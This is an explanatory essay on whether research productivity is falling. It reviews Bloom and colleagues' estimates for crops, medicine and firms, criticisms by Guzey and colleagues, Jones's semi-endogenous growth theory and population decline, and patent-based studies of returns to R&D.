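American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues compare this growth with public and private research on each crop from 1969 to 2009. Their narrow measure of research covers only work on better seeds, including cross-breeding and genetic modification, while their wider measure also includes crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

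| Crop | Rise in effort, seeds only | Fall in research productivity | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | None (a rise of about 1.7-fold) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

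Research productivity fell in seven of the eight calculations, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which research is included. Declines are much smaller when the count also includes research on controlling weeds and insects. This wider count seems more suitable, since yields rise when farmers lose less of their harvest.

The underlying data are also less precise than the decimals imply. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) explain in the *Online Appendix* to the paper that the figures for private research were broken down only by type of work, and those for public research only by crop. They filled the gaps with estimated shares for scattered years and interpolated linearly between them. They had no direct data on how private spending on crop protection was split between crops, so they estimated the split by averaging three related measures.

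### Medicine

Pharmaceutical research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of genuinely new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend. Approvals per unit of research fell 11-fold by 2007, before a run of approvals reduced the overall decline to 5-fold. Counting approvals gives a major cancer drug the same weight as a minor one, so Bloom and colleagues also measure the years of life that patients gained from falling death rates.

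They could not find figures for research spending by disease, so they measured research input by the number of scientific publications. They counted either all publications on a disease or only those reporting clinical trials.

| Disease | Period | Fall in years saved per publication | Fall in years saved per trial publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
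| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

Research productivity for cancer also changed unevenly, rising until the mid-1980s and falling afterwards. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one. Starting the comparison in 1985 instead of 1975 would make the decline look much larger.

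Publications are a poor measure of research effort. Scientists may now publish more papers about the same amount of work, and doctors now run trials for questions they once settled without them. Either change would make research effort appear to have risen more than it did. The medical cases therefore support the general finding only weakly, and the case covering all cancers barely supports it when all publications are counted.

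### Firms

To check whether these fields are typical, Bloom and colleagues compare the R&D of publicly traded American companies with the growth of each firm's sales, market value, employment and sales per worker, averaged by decade. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, while sales growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at only about 12% of these firms.

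Sales growth is a loose measure of innovation, since a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival. Young firms also often grow fast and then slow as they mature, so a group of ageing firms would show falling sales growth per researcher even if research in the economy were as productive as ever.

Bloom and colleagues also left out every decade in which a firm's sales shrank, because innovation would not explain a fall in sales. This could bias the sample, so they repeated the calculation with all growth rates below 1% set to 1%. The sample doubled to 986 firms, and research productivity fell 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold. This check answers the concern about excluded firms but not the one about ageing.

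### How β varies between fields

A 5% yearly fall in research productivity means one thing in a field that advances by 1.5% a year and another in a field that advances by 35%. β takes this into account. It measures how much harder further proportional progress gets as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues write the growth rate of technology A as

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × research effort

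where α is a constant. This is the idea production function dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β), divided by A and with λ set to 1. Research productivity equals α × A^(−β), so it falls by β per cent whenever A rises by 1%. Hence

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of technology

This ratio is about 0.2 for chips (6.8 ÷ 35) and 3.4 for the whole economy (5.3 ÷ 1.56). The full set of estimates in the 2017 paper follows.

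| Field | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole economy | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Moore's law | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only | −9.9 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | −7.3 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seeds only | −3.4 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seeds only | −6.1 | 6.8 |
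| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3 | 3.7 |
| Firms, by sales | −11.1 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by market value | −9.2 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by employment | −14.5 | 1.8 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | −4.5 | 1.1 |

There is no β for medicine, because Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life or numbers of drugs instead of percentage growth.

Diminishing returns are much milder for chips, with an exponent of 0.2, than for the economy as a whole, with an exponent of 3.4. Keeping up the same growth rate takes about 15% more researchers after the number of transistors on a chip doubles (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), but more than ten times as many after TFP doubles (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6). Research productivity has still fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because chip technology has advanced so far. Firms have kept adding researchers because better chips are useful almost everywhere.

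The choice of units explains little of the difference. A β based on transistor counts is too low if the economic value of a chip rises more slowly than its transistor count. If value grew with the square root of the count, for instance, the technology would be growing at 17.5% instead of 35%, and β would be 0.4. But when Bloom and colleagues later used TFP in semiconductor manufacturing, which is closer to the measure for the whole economy, they got a β of about 0.3.

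The β for the whole economy is also less certain than the fall in research productivity. If official figures have always understated TFP growth by half a point, research productivity has fallen only slightly more slowly than estimated, but technology has grown by about 2.1% a year instead of 1.6%. That lowers β from 3.4 to roughly 2.5. An error of this size doesn't cast doubt on diminishing returns, but it can change estimates of how fast they set in, which growth models require.

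### Does the result survive other ways of counting effort?

Dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage may exaggerate the growth of research. More Americans go to college now than in 1950, so the average graduate may be less exceptional. If so, the wage of an equally able researcher has risen faster than the average graduate's. Adding one percentage point a year to wage growth reduces the yearly fall in national research productivity to 4.1% and β to 2.5. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives 4.4% and 2.6. The number of American researchers, which can be counted without wage data, has risen about as much since 1950 as the main measure.

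When more people work on a problem, some may repeat each other's work. Bloom and colleagues' main estimates assume no such duplication (λ = 1). If λ is 0.75, which allows for some duplication, research productivity falls by 4.1% a year nationally and 5.1% a year in chips. The trend switches from a fall to a rise only for cancer research measured by all publications, where research productivity grows by 0.4% a year.

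Research takes time to affect production, so this year's growth may depend on the research of ten years ago. If research effort grows by a steady 4.3% a year, a ten-year lag makes the relevant effort about 35% smaller in every year. Effort still rises by the same proportion between any two dates, so the fall in research productivity is also the same. A lag changes the answer only if it has lengthened or if the growth of research has sped up. If the lag had been five years in the 1930s and were fifteen now, the relevant effort would have risen 15-fold instead of 23-fold. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity falls in two calculations that allow for a lag. For semiconductor TFP they use research from five years earlier, and for crops they compare each year's research with yield growth over the next five years.

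American firms also use foreign discoveries, so it would be reasonable to count researchers worldwide. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, it rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the fall in American research productivity would be at least as large with these wider counts.

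Agriculture is a useful comparison because β has been estimated with both American and global research, here using the faster-growing wage. With American research only, research productivity in farming as a whole fell by 2.7% a year from 1970 to 2007, and β was 1.6. With global research, it fell by 4.5% a year from 1980 to 2010, and β was 2.7. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that leaving out foreign research can substantially understate the diminishing returns.

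### Guzey's criticisms

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a September 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, argues that the evidence is much weaker than the reputation of Bloom et al.'s paper suggests. Some of the objections concern the data, and others what counts as an idea.

They show that the chip result could disappear under four assumptions. They begin with the 8-fold rise from the paper's patent-weighted count. They then suppose that half of today's semiconductor research concerns solar cells, sensors and other uses, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the best engineers moved to software, the average chip researcher could have become a quarter as productive, which would leave no rise. Finally, if ageing and bureaucratic companies have also halved researchers' effectiveness, ideas for better chips have become twice as easy to find.

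Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find a constant number of chip researchers implausible. The first two steps are reasonable corrections to the count, but even after them, research productivity falls by about 3.2% a year, and β for chips is about 0.1.

The step about talent depends on a small change having a very large effect. It assumes that the typical chip researcher slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%. The fourfold loss is inferred from a study of how often mathematically gifted young people later obtained patents and doctorates. Bloom and colleagues had argued that wages already adjust for talent. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability, citing Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.2 times the average for male graduates. They are probably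 right that wages adjust too little. But engineers who left chips for software still count in the national total, so their departure cannot explain the national result.

If bureaucracy makes old companies get less out of each researcher, the main finding that research productivity has fallen is still correct, though the reason is something other than a shortage of ideas.

Another complaint is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress differently from case to case. They use percentages for crop yields and years for life expectancy, although both have risen along roughly straight lines. Guzey and colleagues calculate that under a third measure, in which each further year of life takes more ideas than the last, medical research would have become about 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006. Changing the measure makes the cases harder to compare. It also means that where the measure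 matches the historical trend, as with chips, the result depends almost entirely on how fast research grew. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also raised, in a brief comment, the wider question of why percentage growth should be the benchmark. That question is more about what the word "idea" means than about the data.

Bloom and colleagues replied before the essay came out. They agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said this was why they had studied exponential growth, which underlies rising living standards. They argued that if linear growth takes exponentially growing research, exponential growth is even harder to achieve. On chips, they asked whether anyone believes that as many equally able researchers were working on Moore's law worldwide in 1975 as in 2005. They did not answer the criticisms of their input data one by one.

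Guzey and colleagues also argue that no collection of narrow cases can settle the question, because new fields may replace exhausted ones. Nicholas Bloom made a similar point in an interview with Tyler Cowen. The conclusion therefore depends on the national figures, which are based on TFP, and Guzey and colleagues consider TFP a terrible measure of innovation. They note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970.

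These examples are good evidence that TFP over a single decade, or in a single country, is not a reliable measure of invention. They are weaker evidence against a comparison over seventy years in which most of the change comes from research effort. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true innovation would have to be 23 times as fast now as in the 1930s.

Guzey and colleagues think that official statistics miss a huge amount, above all the value of the internet. They ask readers earning $200,000 a year whether they would rather give up the internet or half their salary, and expect most to keep the internet. If everyone values it that highly, the whole gain arrived within thirty years and the statistics record none of it, they miss a doubling, which adds about 2.3 points to annual growth over that period. Growth in the earlier example would then be 3.3% instead of 1.0%, and research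 productivity would still have fallen more than 12-fold.

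## Do diminishing returns to research bring growth to an end?

Diminishing returns to research slow growth, but they do not end it by themselves. In Charles Jones's 1995 theory, technology grows at a steady rate as long as research effort keeps growing. If effort stays constant, growth keeps slowing but never reaches zero. Technology approaches a ceiling only if effort shrinks. The number of human researchers cannot keep rising as fast as it did in the twentieth century, so the theory predicts much slower growth ahead.

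### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an equation for how much new technology it adds each year:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new technology in a year, and if λ is 0.75 they produce about 1.7 times as much. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

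g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Existing technology can help or hinder research. An engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, because she can use everything discovered in between. But earlier researchers have already solved many of the easier problems. β measures the balance between these two effects. The table shows what the same research effort yields after technology has doubled.

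| β | New technology added per year | Growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 0.2 (computer chips) | Rises by 74% | Falls by 13% |
| 1 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 3 (whole economy) | Falls to a quarter | Falls to an eighth |

The value of 3 is the rounded estimate that *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) takes from Jones's work with Bloom and colleagues.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, set β to zero and λ to 1, so growth equals δ × R and a constant number of researchers can sustain it. Romer's main contribution concerned another property of ideas, which is that everyone can use the same idea at once, while only a few people can share a machine. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person but on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. A larger population can make everyone richer if it finds more ideas.

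Romer chose β largely for convenience. As Crawford points out, Romer wrote that exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered whether research opportunities were running out to be an empirical question, and saw no sign in recent history that they were.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the data contradicted the idea that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, which would have raised a growth rate of 2% to 10%. Jones kept the rest of Romer's model but let β be positive. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

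In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Young (1995) instead supposed that the extra researchers had spread out over more kinds of product. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell within narrow fields, which counts against this defence.

### Steady growth needs growing effort

The growth rate g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β) stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

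growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, r is one third, so research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of about 1.3% a year, and effort that grows by 1% a year sustains about 0.3%.

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year while technology grows by 2%. Finding further improvements gets 6% harder each year (3 × 2%), but effort rises by only 4%, so the growth rate falls by about 2%, from 2.00% to 1.96%. It keeps falling towards 1.3%.

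A single increase in research therefore has only a temporary effect on growth. If technology is growing steadily by 1% a year and a government permanently doubles the share of workers in research, growth at first jumps to 2%, with λ at 1. By Jones's calculation, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. Technology ends up 26% higher than it would have been if β is 3 (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and 32 times higher if β is 0.2 (2^5 = 32).

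This result disappointed economists who had hoped to find policies that raise growth permanently. In another 1995 paper, Jones noted that ordinary government policy doesn't affect long-run growth in his modified model. But a temporary effect that lasts for decades and leaves everyone 26% richer is still worth having.

### What happens if research effort stops growing?

With R constant, only A changes on the right-hand side of the growth equation. When technology grows by g, the growth rate shrinks by β × g of itself:

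dg/dt = −β·g²

This means that 1/g rises by β every year. If growth starts at g0, then after t years

g = g0 / (1 + β·g0·t)

and the level of technology, relative to its starting level, is (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β). Growth halves when β·g0·t reaches 1. With β at 3 and initial growth of 1.3%, that takes 1/(3 × 0.013), or about 26 years. The next halving takes twice as long.

| Years of constant effort | Growth of technology, % a year | Level of technology (start = 1) |
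| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.70 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.42 |

Technology rises without limit, but very slowly. It takes about 180 years to double and about 1,600 years to quadruple. If it grew at a steady 1.3% a year, it would double in 54 years.

The speed of the decline depends heavily on β. If β were 0.2 for the whole economy, as it is for chips, the first halving would take about 385 years. λ makes no difference in this case, because duplication matters only when the number of researchers changes.

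Growth might not slow this smoothly. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that knowledge gradually becomes obsolete. If past discoveries make new ones hard enough to find, a country with unusually advanced technology may lose knowledge faster than it gains it. Discovery becomes easier as its technology slips back, and progress then overshoots in the other direction. The paper describes the numbers that produce its most complex cycles as a stress test, so the cycles are a possibility and not a forecast. Long-run growth in the model still depends on population.

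### Why ideas get harder to find

The simplest explanation is that researchers take the easy ideas first. Economists sometimes model research as a random search in which a new idea is useful only if it beats the best existing one. If all ideas come from the same pool, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth a one in a thousand chance. Crawford mentions that drug researchers call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new medicine has to compete with every good one already on the market.

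The improvements can also get smaller relative to what people already have. Suppose the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are very rare. The best of a thousand ideas is then about 7.5 times as good as the average one. Searching through a thousand times as many ideas, a million in all, raises this to about 14.4 times, which is not quite double.

**The burden of knowledge.** In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) offers a second explanation. As knowledge accumulates, he argues, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. They can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can achieve alone, and specialists also have to work in larger teams. In an earlier version of the paper (2005), Jones derives six predictions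 from this argument and finds evidence for each in data on individual inventors. The argument also fits the trends towards longer doctorates and more collaboration among academics.

Longer training can explain only a small part of the 41-fold fall in American research productivity. If researchers who once worked from age 23 to 63 now start at 28, their careers have shrunk from 40 years to 35, a loss of 12.5%. Narrower expertise could matter more, since a problem that one person could once solve might now take five people. But even a five-fold loss from narrower expertise, combined with shorter careers, would leave most of the fall unexplained.

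An essay called *against the burden of knowledge* argues that new discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers who accepted that the planets orbit the Sun no longer had to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. This is a good example, although the change took longer than the essay suggests. Copernicus still used such circles, and Kepler replaced them with ellipses more than sixty years later. The essay's example of relativity is weaker, because physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's. Such simplifications do reduce what researchers must learn, but if they usually outweighed the new material, doctorates would not have kept getting longer.

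**Recombination.** New ideas also become ingredients for further ideas, which works against diminishing returns. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. In the random search example, moving from a thousand ideas to a million nearly doubled the quality of the best one, so doubling the number of ingredients does the same. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) proves more generally that when the number of ideas people try grows through combination, growth can be exponential even if very good ideas are very rare.

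Recombination makes exponential growth possible, but it doesn't remove the need for more researchers. The best recipe becomes twice as good only when the number of ingredients roughly doubles. If each researcher discovers a fixed number of ingredients a year, a constant research force adds them at a constant rate, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth then slows as in the table above, but more gently, as if β were 1. The result also depends on people testing the new combinations, and testing a million recipes is far more work than testing a thousand.

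### Past growth came from sources that run out

American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year since 1870, but Jones's theory implies that this is well above the rate the country can sustain. Jones divides growth since the 1950s into the following parts.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Points a year | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More education | 0.5 | Nobody can study for a whole lifetime |
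| More people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Better use of workers and other resources | 0.3 | At best, no waste remains |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts while population grows |
| **Total** | **2.0** | |

The table leaves out capital because capital has grown about as fast as output. When firms buy machines as technology improves, Jones attributes the resulting growth to the technology, so his figures for research are larger than those in ordinary growth accounting.

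Only population growth can continue indefinitely, so long-run growth in this calculation is 0.3% a year instead of 2%. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) estimated that up to 75% of growth over the previous fifty years might have come from such temporary sources. Jones later put the share at more than 80%.

Years of schooling have already begun to level off. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in school, and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but more recent generations seem to have stayed slightly below 14. A year of schooling raises a worker's output by roughly 5% to 7%, so gaining almost a year per decade added about half a percentage point to annual growth. Growth loses that contribution once schooling stops lengthening, whatever happens to research.

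Jones's other figures are rougher. The 0.3 points for better use of resources come mainly from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and he says he pencilled the number in. To divide growth between the last two sources, he assumed that r is one third and that the labour force grows by 1% a year. On those assumptions, population growth accounts for 0.3 points of the 1 point that new ideas contribute, and he assigned the rest to the rising share of researchers.

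A higher r would mean much faster long-run growth. Jones cites a study of German refugees resettled after the Second World War that implies an r of 0.89, and a study of European immigration to America that gives values between 0.7 and 1.3. With r at 0.89 and population growth of 1%, long-run growth would be about 0.9% a year, which is still less than half the historical rate. Jones suspects that these estimates are too high for a whole country, because a region that attracts people may gain partly at the expense of other regions.

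Growth has been steadier than one might expect from a series of temporary boosts. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts growth in income per person at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. An essay in Asterisk, which blames markets more than scarcer ideas for the recent slowdown, argues that it would be an incredible coincidence if the effects of every policy and event in history cancelled out to leave growth this steady. The objection has some force, but schooling lengthened at a fairly steady pace for most of the twentieth century, and a boost like that can keep growth steady for a century before it runs out.

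### Is the number of researchers still growing fast enough?

Research effort has started to grow more slowly in rich countries. The last two columns apply an r of one third to Jones's figures for research employment.

| Researchers in | Growth to 2003, % a year | Growth 2003–18, % a year | Technological growth this sustains: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (from 1981) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
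| OECD countries (from 1981) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| OECD, China and Russia (from 1991) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the slowdown disappears when the count includes China, but Jones doesn't know how much weight to give Chinese research, since some of it went into catching up with existing technology.

This slowdown in research explains little of the fall in American productivity growth after 2004. If technology had been growing at the sustainable 1.1% and growth in research effort then dropped to 2.1%, technological growth would, by the formula, still be about 1.0% ten years later. Measured TFP growth fell by much more, 0.6 percentage points. The semi-endogenous model is more useful for predicting a long, gradual decline than for explaining a sudden one.

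The world could still add many more researchers. Jones notes that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research full time. As China, India and other countries grow richer, that number could increase three- or seven-fold, which would eventually raise technology by 44% or 91%. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could raise annual growth by up to 0.3 points for a century.

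Adding the higher of these estimates to the 0.3 points from population growth gives about 1% a year, half the historical rate. Both gains are also temporary, but they could postpone a severe slowdown until the next century, which is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as a forecast for the next few decades.

Effective research effort could also keep growing with a constant number of researchers if each generation were more capable than the last by a constant percentage. Jones considers this unlikely. Studying for 20 years makes a person more productive, but the next generation has to study for 20 years to reach the same point. For ability to grow exponentially, children whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence for that.

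### If the population shrinks

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population falls instead of levelling off. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Between 2015 and 2020 the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The world average was still 2.5, but it had been falling for decades.

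If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage each year, all the research that people will ever do adds up to a finite amount. At a decline of 1% a year, it equals 100 years of research at today's level. With λ at 1, technology therefore approaches the level that a constant research force would reach in 100 years. In the example with β at 3 and initial growth of 1.3%, that is 1.70 times today's level. For a decline of η a year, the general formula is

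final level ÷ present level = (1 + β·g0/(λ·η))^(1/β)

Technology can advance further if research effort declines more slowly. With a decline of 0.5% a year, all future research adds up to 200 years of today's effort, and technology approaches 2.06 times its present level. Jones starts from growth of 1% and a population decline of 1%, and finds that living standards would end up 60% to 90% higher than today. Even in Romer's model, which has no diminishing returns, living standards would level off at 2.7 times their present level.

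He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson on population decline. Living standards stagnate while the population falls toward zero. Having fewer people to share the existing machines would not keep incomes rising, because machines wear out by 3% to 5% a year or more, much faster than the population is likely to shrink.

The number of researchers could hold steady while the population falls if a growing share of people went into research. If the population fell by 1% a year, the share would have to rise by 1% a year. Starting from about 0.14% of the world's population, it would take some 350 years to reach 5%. That would postpone the ceiling, but growth would still decay as it does when the number of researchers is constant. For the number of researchers to grow by 4% a year, the share would have to rise by about 5% a year, and it would reach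 5% of the population in about 70 years.

The population may also not shrink forever. Jones mentions that groups with high birth rates could make up a growing share of the population, as ultra-Orthodox Jews do in Israel, where they have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Governments might encourage larger families too. In Jones's model, parents have fewer children than would be best for society because they don't take into account that their children's ideas could benefit everyone. But he finds that a government can wait too long to act, because once new ideas add almost nothing to what people already know, the ideas that more people might find are no longer a reason to reverse the decline.

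This is the strongest version of the claim that growth has peaked. It requires only that β is well above zero and that the number of researchers cannot keep growing much faster than the population. Ideas need not run out, and growth could stay near its present rate for several decades. The evidence for the first condition is good, and the second holds as long as researchers are people, because their share of the population cannot rise forever. But Fernald and Jones pointed out in 2014 that machines able to replace people in research would let research effort grow without population growth.

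## Is something other than scarcer ideas behind the slowdown?

Something other than scarcer ideas is probably behind part of the slowdown. Research has to yield ideas, and firms then have to turn those ideas into output, so growth per researcher can fall because either step has become harder. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with growth, while newer studies look at the two steps separately. These studies find that American firms get at least as many patents from their research as they did in the 1970s, but none shows that the extra research has brought faster growth.

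### Four tests using patents

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched American patents to confidential Census Bureau records of almost all private employers from 1977 to 2021. They treat each patent as an idea. Because patents differ greatly in importance, they also count how often other firms' later patents cite them, and how many are "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They then test four meanings of the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find".

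Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose about 1.5-fold between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, which contradicts the simplest explanation for the slowdown, that a dollar of research buys fewer patents. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher than they began, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back. Adjusting R&D spending for researchers' wages instead of prices, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make the rise steeper. If wages grew one percentage point a year faster than prices over those 35 years, patents per researcher roughly doubled.

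Much of the earlier work relied on publicly traded firms, whose patents per dollar ended lower than they started. But these firms' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%, so studies limited to either group miss a growing part of American invention.

The average could also hold up while each additional dollar achieves less. Fort and colleagues test this by comparing a firm's patents in years when it had done more research with its patents in years when it had done less. The elasticity of patents with respect to R&D rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so doubling a firm's R&D was associated with about 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more at the end. Both figures are far below 100%, which means returns within a firm diminish, but less sharply than they used to.

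The third test is whether all firms now patent less for a given amount of research. For each five-year period, Fort and colleagues estimate the average level of patenting common to all firms, after allowing for each firm's research. This comes closest to measuring β, because the stock of existing knowledge is the same for every firm. If past discoveries make new ones harder, this average should fall. They ran 18 versions of the test, using different counts of patents and research, and found a statistically significant long-run fall in only two.

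One of those two is the most direct comparison, between patents granted and R&D spending. Patents grew much more slowly than R&D alone would have predicted. But that fall is hard to interpret, because when the elasticity rises, the model predicts more patents from large research budgets, and the common average has to drop to fit the same data.

Finally, ideas might be as plentiful as ever but do less for output, though Fort and colleagues find no sign of this in firms' own growth. In 1977–82, if a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster, and by 2012–17 that difference had risen to 3.7 points. This also counts against the suspicion that firms now patent trivial things, which should have weakened the link between patents and growth.

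To see what did slow down, Fort and colleagues divide the sales growth of patenting firms into parts.

| Percentage points over five years | Sales growth | Own patents | Employment | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
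| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every period. Employment reduced growth between 2002 and 2012, and the factors in the last column, which are mostly common to all firms, also reduced it from 2007. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

The decline in common growth looks larger or smaller depending on the starting point. The last column is lowest in 1977–82, which ended in a deep recession. Its peak in 1987–92 is partly an artefact of the Census Bureau adding finance to its survey in 1992. When Fort and colleagues repeat the exercise for sales per worker, common growth ends up about where it was in 1977–82.

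### More patents without faster growth

Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by research, while Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate by research. An invented example shows that the first ratio can rise while the second falls, so Fort and colleagues' results don't necessarily refute those of Bloom and colleagues.

| | At first | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 100 | 300 |
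| Existing ideas | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| New ideas a year | 20 | 90 |
| New ideas per researcher | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Growth of the stock of ideas | 2% | 3% |
| Growth per researcher | 0.02% | 0.01% |

In this example, each researcher finds 1.5 times as many ideas as before but adds half as much to the growth rate, so β is about 0.6. If patents are a good count of ideas, a rise in patents per researcher is evidence that β is below 1, but it doesn't support Romer's assumption that β is zero.

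The example can be consistent with the much higher β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, because they measure it in units of TFP. If 1% more patents raises TFP by only 0.2%, a β of 0.63 in patents is equivalent to a β of about 3.1 in TFP (0.63 ÷ 0.2).

Growth per unit of research also fell in Fort and colleagues' own data. R&D nearly tripled, yet patents contributed an average of 2.3 points to sales growth in both the first three and the last three periods of the table. Fort and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and offer several reasons for it. More patents a year need not mean a faster-growing stock of patents, and discoveries come in unpredictable bursts. American firms also produce more of their goods abroad, while the data include only sales from their American sites. Fort and colleagues add that the national stock of patents did grow faster over the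 period. To match Romer's model, though, its growth rate would have had to rise about as much as research did.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret. Fort and colleagues concede that the unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be the ones getting scarcer. The estimates are also not causal, since a firm with a promising technology may both spend more on research and file more patents because of it. Fort and colleagues reply that this could produce a rising elasticity only if such opportunities had grown over time, which would fit badly with scarcer ideas. The elasticity could also have risen because firms became more willing to patent their inventions.

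The most important objection concerns common growth, the last column of the growth table, which includes everything that firms gain from one another's discoveries. Fort and colleagues suspect that large firms have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas. They point out that firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 59% of breakthrough patents in the 1990s and about 70% by the 2010s. If keeping rivals away has weakened spillovers, the problem lies in markets. But the data cannot distinguish this from a kind of scarcity of ideas, in which common growth falls because new inventions are less useful to other firms than old ones were.

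### Research that displaces rivals

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find that returns to R&D in manufacturing rose between 1976 and 2018. They compare a firm's R&D with the TFP of its factories a year later, using more than 670,000 yearly observations. In 1977–91, 10% more R&D went with about 0.1% higher TFP, and by 2008–18 the figure was nearly 0.2%. The result is almost the same when they use only the differences in R&D that tax credits predict, which makes it less likely that the link exists simply because productive firms spend more on research.

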